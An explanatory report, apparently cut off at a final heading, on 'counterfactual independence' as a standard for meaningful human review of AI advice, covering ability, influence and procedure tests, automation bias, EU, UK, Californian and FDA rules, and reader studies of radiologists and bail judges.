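# Counterfactual independence as a standard for meaningful human oversight of AI advice

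## What it means for a human judgement to be independent of AI advice

Many organisations use AI systems to advise people who make the final decision. For example, a hospital's software marks a suspicious scan, or a benefits agency's software scores a claim. AI advice is any such recommendation, score, draft or analysis, and the reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept, change or reject it. Human oversight means having a reviewer do this so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. Many laws require human oversight but seldom specify how to tell a real review from a mere signature. One possible standard is counterfactual independence, meaning that the reviewer could have reached the conclusion without the AI. The phrase is not a settled term in law or science, and it conflates three tests that can give different results for the same person.

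Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with an AI tool, which marks a region as suspicious and recommends recalling the patient for more tests. The radiologist looks at the image, agrees and signs, and the patient does have cancer. The AI and the radiologist were both right, but that doesn't show whether the radiologist checked the AI's recommendation, because a radiologist who studied the image carefully and one who signs everything would both have signed. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, makes the same point about an imaginary hospital tool, whose diagnoses don't become more accurate just because a doctor approves them, though patients may trust them more as a result.

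The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argued that their agreement should add nothing to an outsider's confidence, even though the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru. The same reasoning applies to the radiologist. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the AI marks 90 per cent of scans with cancer and 10 per cent of scans without. A mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. The radiologist's signature multiplies the odds again, by the chance of signing when the mark is correct divided by the chance of signing when it is false. For a radiologist who signs everything, that factor is one, so the signature doesn't change the odds. For one who signs 80 per cent of the correct marks and 20 per cent of the false ones, the factor is four, so the mark and signature together multiply the odds by 36.

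A signature is evidence that the AI is right only if the signature would have been less likely had the AI been wrong. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that his principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. That dispute matters little for the radiologist, because once the AI's output is known, agreement from someone who would have approved any output does not change the odds that the output is right.

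### How advice pulls on a reviewer

A reviewer can fail to check AI advice without being lazy, because of anchoring, the influence of a value or answer seen first on a later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel was plainly irrelevant to the question, but an AI's score is usually relevant to the reviewer's decision, which makes it harder to say how much of its influence is a mistake.

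Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A radiologist may be showing automation bias if they recall a patient because an AI tool marked a region, even though they can see that the region has looked the same for ten years.

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that over-reliance is not a feeling or an attitude, and traces the two terms to an older typology of "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. However, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers sometimes call over-reliance "automation bias" or "anchoring bias", which confuses the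 behaviour with its cause.

We can't tell whether a reviewer's judgement was independent of AI advice without knowing what the reviewer would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten scored only the advice and the final decision. By that measure, a person who makes the same mistake as the AI counts as over-reliant, even if they would have made it unaided.

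### Three tests and three potential decisions

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a patient, there are three decisions that a reviewer might make on any one case:

- D(no advice), the decision without seeing the AI's output, which is the reviewer's unaided judgement;
- D(AI says yes), the decision after the AI recommends yes;
- D(AI says no), the decision after the AI recommends no.

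*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses this scheme to study how managers respond to hiring recommendations. The scheme also distinguishes the three tests.

The ability test checks whether the reviewer could have reached the conclusion without advice. It compares D(no advice) with the conclusion on file or, better, with a correct answer that someone has established separately. For the test to be useful, "could" should mean with the same file and in the same few minutes, since almost anyone could work out more with a whole afternoon.

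A reviewer passes the influence test on a given case if their decision would be the same whether the AI said yes or no, that is, if D(AI says yes) = D(AI says no).

A review passes the procedure test if the reviewer formed a judgement before seeing the advice, whatever the reviewer decides. A hospital can meet this condition by having the software hide the mark until the radiologist has entered an answer.

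The four invented radiologists below read the same mammogram. The right answer is yes, recall the patient.

| Reviewer | D(no advice) | D(AI says yes) | D(AI says no) | Ability | Influence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, able but follows any advice | yes | yes | no | pass | fail | fail |
| Bruno, stubborn and wrong | no | no | no | fail | pass | pass |
| Carla, answers first, then gives way | no | yes | no | fail | fail | pass |
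| David, able and firm, sees the advice first | yes | yes | yes | pass | pass | fail |

Anna is highly skilled, but her skill doesn't protect the patient, because she would have sent the patient home if the AI had recommended it. Bruno judges completely independently of the AI but misses the cancer. Carla's file looks the most conscientious of the four because it has a first answer, a timestamp and a revision, but her final decision is the AI's. David never wrote down a first answer, but he didn't need one to judge independently.

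Three decisions with two possible values each give eight patterns, and the table shows four of them. McLaughlin and Spiess sort the eight into four types of response. Some people ignore the recommendation and some comply with it. Others "defy" it, always doing the opposite of what the AI recommends, and others "change", departing from their unaided decision whenever they receive a recommendation, whichever way it points. McLaughlin and Spiess set aside defying and changing by assuming that a recommendation can only move a person towards the decision it recommends, which leaves the four patterns in the table. A reviewer who resents the software may break this assumption, but it is a natural starting point.

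### The decisions nobody sees

The AI recommended yes on the actual day, so the only observed decision is D(AI says yes). Bruno said no, while Anna, Carla and David all said yes, and their approvals look identical in the record. A correct approval therefore rules out one of the four patterns but leaves open whether the reviewer was able, was swayed by the advice, or both. Better record-keeping cannot close this gap, because the decision a person would have made under other circumstances did not happen.

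Having the reviewer answer first reveals a second decision, or something close to it. If the first answer was no and the final one yes, the reviewer looks like Carla. If both were yes, the reviewer could be like Anna or David, who differ only in what they would have done had the AI recommended no. For the same reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, do not infer reliance from any case in which the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree.

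Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give two reasons to distrust what reviewers say they would have decided without AI. Experts tend to overrate their own accuracy, and people who know how a case turned out tend to believe they would have predicted it. They describe a malpractice suit, which did not involve AI, in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000 over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The defence had argued that only someone who already knew where the cancer was could have read the image correctly, and that colleagues who claimed they would have spotted it were speaking with hindsight.

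The effect of advice is easier to detect across groups of cases than in a single case. If advice is given in randomly chosen cases, the cases with and without it are alike on average, so a difference in the decisions is the effect of the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula-based risk tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases where the judge did. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is evidence that the recommendation had a modest influence on the judge, who still went against it in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. Seeing the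 recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

Another design varies what the AI recommends instead of comparing advice with no advice. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants assigned an aggressive AI recommendation chose riskier portfolios, although the portfolios differed by less than the recommendations did. This applies the influence test to a group. Because every participant received advice, the experiment cannot show what they would have chosen alone, so it does not test ability.

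Averages can also conceal errors that the AI causes. In an illustration by Lehner and Yeo, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, and clinicians would find 145 of those cancers unaided and 160 with the AI. The gain of 15 consists of 25 cancers found because of the AI minus 10 missed because of it, but 15 found and none missed would give the same totals. Comparing a group of clinicians who use the AI with a separate group who don't would therefore show the net gain but not the 10 missed cancers. An auditor can test the standard on a body of cases, or on one reviewer's work over many cases, but cannot tell from a single approval whether it was met.

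"No advice" can describe a reviewer who loses the tool today after using it all along, or one who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the two and point out that past exposure to an algorithm can change how people decide without it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with such changes in behaviour. Testing whether today's reviewer can catch today's error requires a comparison with the reviewer who loses the tool today. A comparison with the reviewer who never had it shows how using the tool has affected the reviewer. Answering before seeing the advice does not fully protect independence either. In an experiment where 46 people used an AI tool to tell three diseases apart, von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated use could influence the estimates people gave before the advice appeared.

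### Why an unmoved reviewer is not the goal

If all of David's decisions would be the same with the tool switched off, he gains nothing from it, even on the mammograms he would get wrong alone. Advice can improve a yes-or-no decision only by changing a mistaken one. When it does, the reviewer fails the ability test, and also fails the influence test if the opposite advice would have left the mistake in place. A rule that required reviewers to pass both tests in every case would therefore rule out every case in which the advice improved the decision.

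It makes more sense to assess influence separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this to tests of people who work with AI: a test of how well they catch errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. A test that measured only error-catching would give Bruno a perfect score. Von Felten and colleagues use two scores with the same aim: the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to correct advice, and the share in which a person who started out right resists wrong advice. Ideally, both scores equal one. Whether deferring to a better adviser counts as a failure at all is a separate dispute.

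### Where the idea comes from

The worry behind the standard is decades older than AI advice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plant operators, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation itself undermines both jobs.

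Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects. An operator who has only been watching is out of practice, but has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

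Even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are," so an operator can pass a test of procedure without paying attention. The deepest difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the human should accept or refuse the computer's. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. She still suggested some practical remedies, either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

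Her operators mostly watched machines that acted by themselves, whereas a reviewer of AI advice usually has to act before anything happens. The methods for studying that situation come from psychological research on advice-taking, in which a "judge" forms an answer, hears from an adviser and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 follow this sequence and 20 used lay participants, so the method has been tested much less on professionals like the radiologist.

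The demand that human involvement be more than nominal also comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and lawyers asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build on that debate and come closest to stating the standard outright when they ask whether "the human could in principle form the same judgment through independent means". A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file meets this standard. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay does not, though few people would call the surgeon a rubber stamp. A harder case is the intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has developed around the system's alerts. Even when overruling an alert, such a doctor may still be relying on a sense of danger that the alerts shaped.

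Baum and Laux also distinguish this from a simpler kind of dependence. If software waits for a person to press "approve", that person is necessary to every decision, but may press the button every time without exercising any judgement. Baum and Laux argue that someone who does this is not an overseer.

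## What laws and regulators ask of the reviewer

Lawmakers use human review in two ways. The EU AI Act requires companies that build or use certain AI systems to arrange for people to oversee them. In data protection law and in US rules on medical software, human review works more like an exemption, because stricter rules do not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to describe their reviewers as more active than they are. Each of these laws can be compared with the tests of ability, influence and procedure.

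### Oversight as a duty: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies most of its obligations to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. The human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as they stood in July 2026, require the provider (the company that builds the system) to supply it in a form that lets reviewers understand its limitations, interpret its output and stop it. Reviewers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

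Anna, the skilled radiologist who follows any advice, could work under a system that meets all of these conditions. Even if she has learned about automation bias in training and has an override button on her screen, she would still send the patient home if the AI recommended it. Article 14 comes closest to the ability test, but it concerns the ability to understand and control the system rather than the ability to read the mammogram.

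Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* takes competence to mean that the reviewer is an expert in the subject, rather than whoever is available. It also argues that reviewers lack real authority if their manager treats every override as an exception to investigate.

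The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This resembles the procedure test, but the two people only have to work separately from each other. Both may see the system's match before they look at the faces, so a misleading match could mislead both. Under recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), one of them may be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such systems are especially likely to be useful.

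The order of human and machine judgement matters more in Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The article can exempt a system that looks for departures from a person's usual pattern of decisions, as long as the system isn't meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. An example is software that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, which summarises the Commission's draft of May 2026, explains that merely adding a reviewer to a high-risk system doesn't change its status.

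None of these duties applied as of December 2026. Most high-risk systems were due to come under them in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring or benefits.
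- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
- Systems already in use before the relevant date are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission also still had to give organisations practical guidance on the requirements. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave compliance to later guidelines.

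Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, makes a more concrete suggestion in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). It proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives some wrong recommendations. In its example, a doctor overseeing an insulin pump sees an unsuitable dose and has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This tests whether the doctor can both resist bad advice and do the task. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. Reviewers who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual, so their results could overstate their normal performance.

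### When human involvement is real enough to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of this rule, which would let an organisation avoid it by having an employee click "approve". They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

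In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

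The ruling comes closest to the influence test because it depends on how far the output determines what people do. But a high rate of refusals after poor scores doesn't by itself prove influence, since the bank's staff might have refused most of the same applicants anyway. A court usually can't tell whether they would have, and where staff see little except the score, it may be reasonable to infer that the score decided the matter. The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be.

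The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, would make that inference more readily. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, the EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It considers it a common mistake to assume that a decision isn't automated as long as a person supervises it. It recommends presuming automation wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool.

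Another mistaken assumption is that reviewers always have the authority to disagree. The EDPS points out that they may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It also cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

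The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. This standard concerns results, so it doesn't match any of the three tests. Bruno, who ignores the AI and misses the cancer, would fail it despite his complete independence. A reviewer who couldn't have made the diagnosis alone would pass if they corrected some of the AI's errors and left its correct answers in place. Applying the standard requires a way to know which answers were correct.

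In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. The authority focused on working conditions, and the draft recognises that time pressure or a confusing interface can affect a reviewer's assessment even if the reviewer is formally free to disagree. Of the three tests, this is closest to ability, meaning what a person can do with the actual file in the time available.

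### The British recruiters who read only the high scorers

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this rule must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same wording and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The government can issue regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

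The Act also made it easier to automate decisions lawfully. Inside Privacy reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a shift from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to giving people a right to challenge them. An employer can now automate most decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

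In March 2026 the ICO published findings from more than 30 employers that used automated tools in recruitment, a figure given in A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were often making solely automated decisions. Its test for meaningful involvement is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it".

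In the ICO's case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore include human decisions about some applicants and automated decisions about others.

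Under this pattern, a strong candidate wrongly marked red is rejected without anyone finding out. If the tool wrongly marks a weak candidate green, the manager may notice when reading the answers or at an interview. The ICO therefore expects meaningful involvement in every decision about each candidate, unless the employer accepts that the decisions are automated and applies the safeguards. People who helped to design the scoring model don't count as reviewers, because they did their work long before any particular candidate applied.

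The ICO's test is closest to the influence test, because a person has no real influence over an outcome that the score settles. A single approval can't prove that a reviewer judged independently, but records can sometimes prove that the reviewer didn't. If a log shows that the manager never opened a candidate's answers, the manager can't have checked the score against them, though opening them would show only that a check was possible.

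At the same time, the ICO published its detailed guidance on automated decisions as a draft for consultation. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

California is more permissive. Its privacy agency's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business falls outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which is close to the SCHUFA ruling. Under the final version, a business could stay outside the rules even if its reviewer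 went through every file and followed the score every time. The Californian requirements are closest to the ability test, but they concern the reviewer's ability to use the output and don't require the ability to decide without it.

### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

US law on medical software comes closest to mentioning independent judgement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted from this regulation some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. The exemption applies only if the developer intends to let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and does not intend them to "rely primarily" on the recommendations when deciding about a patient.

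The current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. It is not legally binding. Software has to meet all four of the following criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
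3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The radiologist's mammogram tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it is a medical device no matter how well the radiologist can read mammograms without it. Software that uses only the radiologist's written report can still be exempt.

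Under the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options and leave the judgement to the professional. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment doesn't meet it. However, under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking history, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. In the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute this exclusion to the fourth criterion. The exception makes the fourth criterion more important, because a professional who sees a single recommendation has no listed alternatives to compare it with.

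To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show facts about the particular patient and note any missing data. One example the FDA considers acceptable is software that lists treatments for patients with kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and notes any expected information missing from the record.

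The FDA also gives examples of software that fails the fourth criterion. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's findings and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. It fails because it doesn't adequately disclose what information it used, which variables mattered most to the recommendation, or whether the developer tested it on data independent of the training data. Another program ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on, or identify those that best match the patient. Neither failure depends on accuracy, so even a very accurate program can fail if clinicians can't see the basis of its advice.

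The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't explained when a decision is "time-critical".

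### Reviewing a basis and reaching a conclusion

A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation without being able to reach the same conclusion alone. Suppose that Elena, a doctor who treats patients with kidney failure, uses the software in the FDA's acceptable example. The treatment at the top of its list comes from a guideline she had forgotten. She reads the guideline passage, compares it with the patient's results and finds that they match. She has reviewed the basis of the recommendation, but she fails the ability test because she would not have reached the conclusion without the software.

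Farid has treated such patients for twenty years and would have chosen the same treatment unaided. His software produces the same list but doesn't show its sources or inputs. Farid passes the ability test, but his software fails the fourth criterion because he can't review the basis of the recommendation. Software could also meet that criterion when its user fails the ability test.

They also protect patients against different errors. Elena can notice if the software has misread the guideline or used an old test result. She is less likely to notice that it has left out a better treatment, because she is checking the software's argument. Farid would probably notice the omission, since he has his own idea of what the list should contain. But if the software's list differs from his, he can't find out whether it made a mistake or used a fact he overlooked.

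The phrase "rely primarily" is closer to the influence test, but it concerns what the developer intends, not what clinicians do. Clinicians could accept every recommendation without opening the software's explanations, even if those explanations are clear. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to do usability testing to see whether their software meets the criterion. It doesn't recommend comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the software, or having clinicians decide before they see the recommendation.

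Software that fails the criterion can still be legal, but it remains under the FDA's authority as a device, so the agency can examine the product itself. US law therefore relies more on the regulator when clinicians are less able to check the advice. Regulation is a different kind of protection from a reviewer who can do the work alone, and it can cover software whose conclusions few clinicians could have reached.

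### Competence, authority, time and proof

The main legal rules differ in what they require of the reviewer. The table includes official guidance where it clarifies a statute.

| Rule | Closest test | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to oversee the system | Required | Required | Not mentioned expressly |
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Influence | In guidelines | In guidelines | Not mentioned expressly |
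| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Influence | In ICO's test | In ICO's test | Not part of the test |
| California's privacy regulations | Ability to use the output | Required | Required | Not mentioned expressly |
| US exemption for clinical software | Ability to check the basis; influence | User needs suitable training | Left to the professional's own judgement | Needed for independent review |

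Competence and authority appear in laws and guidance much more often than time does, although a reviewer needs all three. A hiring manager with 800 applications to review by Friday may have the skill and the right to overrule every score, but can't read every application carefully. The FDA addresses time most directly, by refusing the exemption to software for urgent decisions. The Dutch draft also considers time pressure, and the ICO criticised employers who could not show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications.

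The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, so a regulator may demand evidence from a company that claims meaningful human involvement. The company might produce training records, written instructions and logs of overrides. These can show that reviewers had the opportunity to disagree, but not what they would have decided without the AI.

None of these rules expressly requires proof that the reviewer could have reached the conclusion alone or would have resisted the opposite advice, and none generally requires reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI's output. AESIA's forced errors are the closest thing to a direct test of independent judgement, but they are voluntary. A European technical standard on human oversight was still in development when AESIA published its guide, and it could set more specific requirements before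 the AI Act's duties begin to apply.

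## Measuring what reviewers can do without the AI, and whether they lose it

Anyone applying the ability test needs to know how well reviewers do the work without the AI. Researchers usually measure this with a reader study, in which the same people judge the same cases once with the AI's advice and once without it. They score both rounds against the ground truth, a correct answer established separately for each case. Because the people and the cases stay the same, a difference between the rounds can't come from easier cases or a more skilful group.

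Reviewers' unaided ability needs to be measured more than once, because it may change as they use the tool. That change is much harder to measure than ability at a single point, and there is less evidence on it than confident claims about "deskilling" suggest.

### Reading the same mammograms twice

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British study of software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Fifty professionals, 30 of them radiologists, each read the mammograms of 180 women with and without the marks, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer, and the software had marked the cancer correctly in 45 of them. The team that ran the study had found no significant effect of the marks on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they cleared.

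Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid opposite effects. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. They rated each reader by the share of women with cancer the reader recalled for more tests, minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalls 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 20 per cent of the healthy women scores 0.6, and one who recalls women at random scores about zero. They then modelled how the software's effect varied with both ratings.

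With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers found about 40 per cent of the 15 difficult cancers unaided, and 14.5 percentage points fewer with the software (interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The software had correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, so a likely explanation is that readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The trade publication Patient Care reported a similar pattern in another mammography study. When doctors worked alone, they found 37.4 per cent of the cancers that the software left unmarked, compared with 30.1 per cent when they had the software. However, when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, the effect on the six skilled readers was not significant for either set of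 cancers.

The analysis was also exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "skilled" and "difficult" after seeing where the model showed an effect. They also picked the six skilled readers by their unaided scores, and people chosen for a high score tend to do worse next time anyway. But luck alone should only have brought them back towards the other readers, who found 29 per cent of the difficult cancers unaided. With the software, the six fell below that, to about 26 per cent. The result for the skilled readers rests on about 90 readings. The software is also old (US regulators approved it in 1998), and a more accurate tool would leave fewer cancers unmarked.

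If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that its best readers are safe from bad advice. They would find difficult cancers when tested without the tool but miss some of them when it is on.

### What can spoil the baseline

All 50 readers found the same 18 of the 60 cancers without help, so those 18 could not show whether the software helped anyone or whether one reader was better than another. If a hospital tested its staff only on such easy cases, every reader would pass. A test set needs enough difficult cases, particularly ones that the AI gets wrong, because those are the cases where the patient depends on the reader.

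But a set full of difficult cases doesn't resemble ordinary work either. A third of the women in the study had cancer, far more than in routine screening, and a reader who expects to see many cancers may recall patients more readily. Readers also know that their mistakes in a study won't harm patients and that someone is scoring them, which could make them more or less careful than usual.

Readers may also remember a case from the first round. If they repeat their earlier answer, the two rounds look more alike than they should, and the study understates the AI's effect. Random order stops memory from favouring one condition, but the study still understates the effect. Researchers can leave a longer gap between the rounds, or use so many cases that readers remember few of them.

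With general-purpose AI, it can be hard to ensure that people complete the unaided round without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran pilot studies in which they told some programmers not to use AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of them used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of each participant's screen. An employer who asks staff to complete a test on their own computers without AI should expect the same difficulty.

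### The judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone

A reader study requires knowing the right answer for every case, but some decisions make that impossible. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble when released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

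Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare decisions despite this problem. They used the Dane County bail trial, in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that each half contains 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 get into trouble. With it, the judge releases 730, of whom 610 behave and 120 get into trouble.

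The number of defendants per 1,000 who would behave if released, N, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. The judge therefore demanded unnecessary bail from N − 600 people without the recommendation and from N − 610 with it, which is 10 fewer whatever N is. There were also 30 fewer releases that ended in trouble, so the recommendation prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, even though the judge's total number of errors remains unknown.

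Researchers can use the same data to partly work out how well the tool would have done alone, although no court let it decide. They can calculate its recommendation for every defendant. Where the recommendation matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong. Where the tool recommends bail and the judge releases the defendant, the outcome shows which was right. The only cases in which researchers can't tell are those where the tool recommends release and the judge demands bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases the judge decided without advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst that the tool could have done.

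Even at the favourable end of that range, following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. These are interim results from one county and a simple scoring formula. But the recommendation's small influence on the judge fits the wider literature on criminal courts, which Dyevre (2026) reviewed in *Man and Machine*. The review found that such tools have changed judges' decisions little, if at all, both before trial and at sentencing.

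The three-way comparison shows whether the reviewer's unaided judgement is worth protecting, which an auditor cannot learn by testing only the reviewer. In Dane County it was worth protecting, because the judge alone did better than the tool alone.

However, the judge saw the tool's recommendations in the other half of the cases, so the trial can't show whether using the tool had changed the judge's unaided ability. Testing this would require a measurement from before the judge started using the tool.

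### The Polish colonoscopy study

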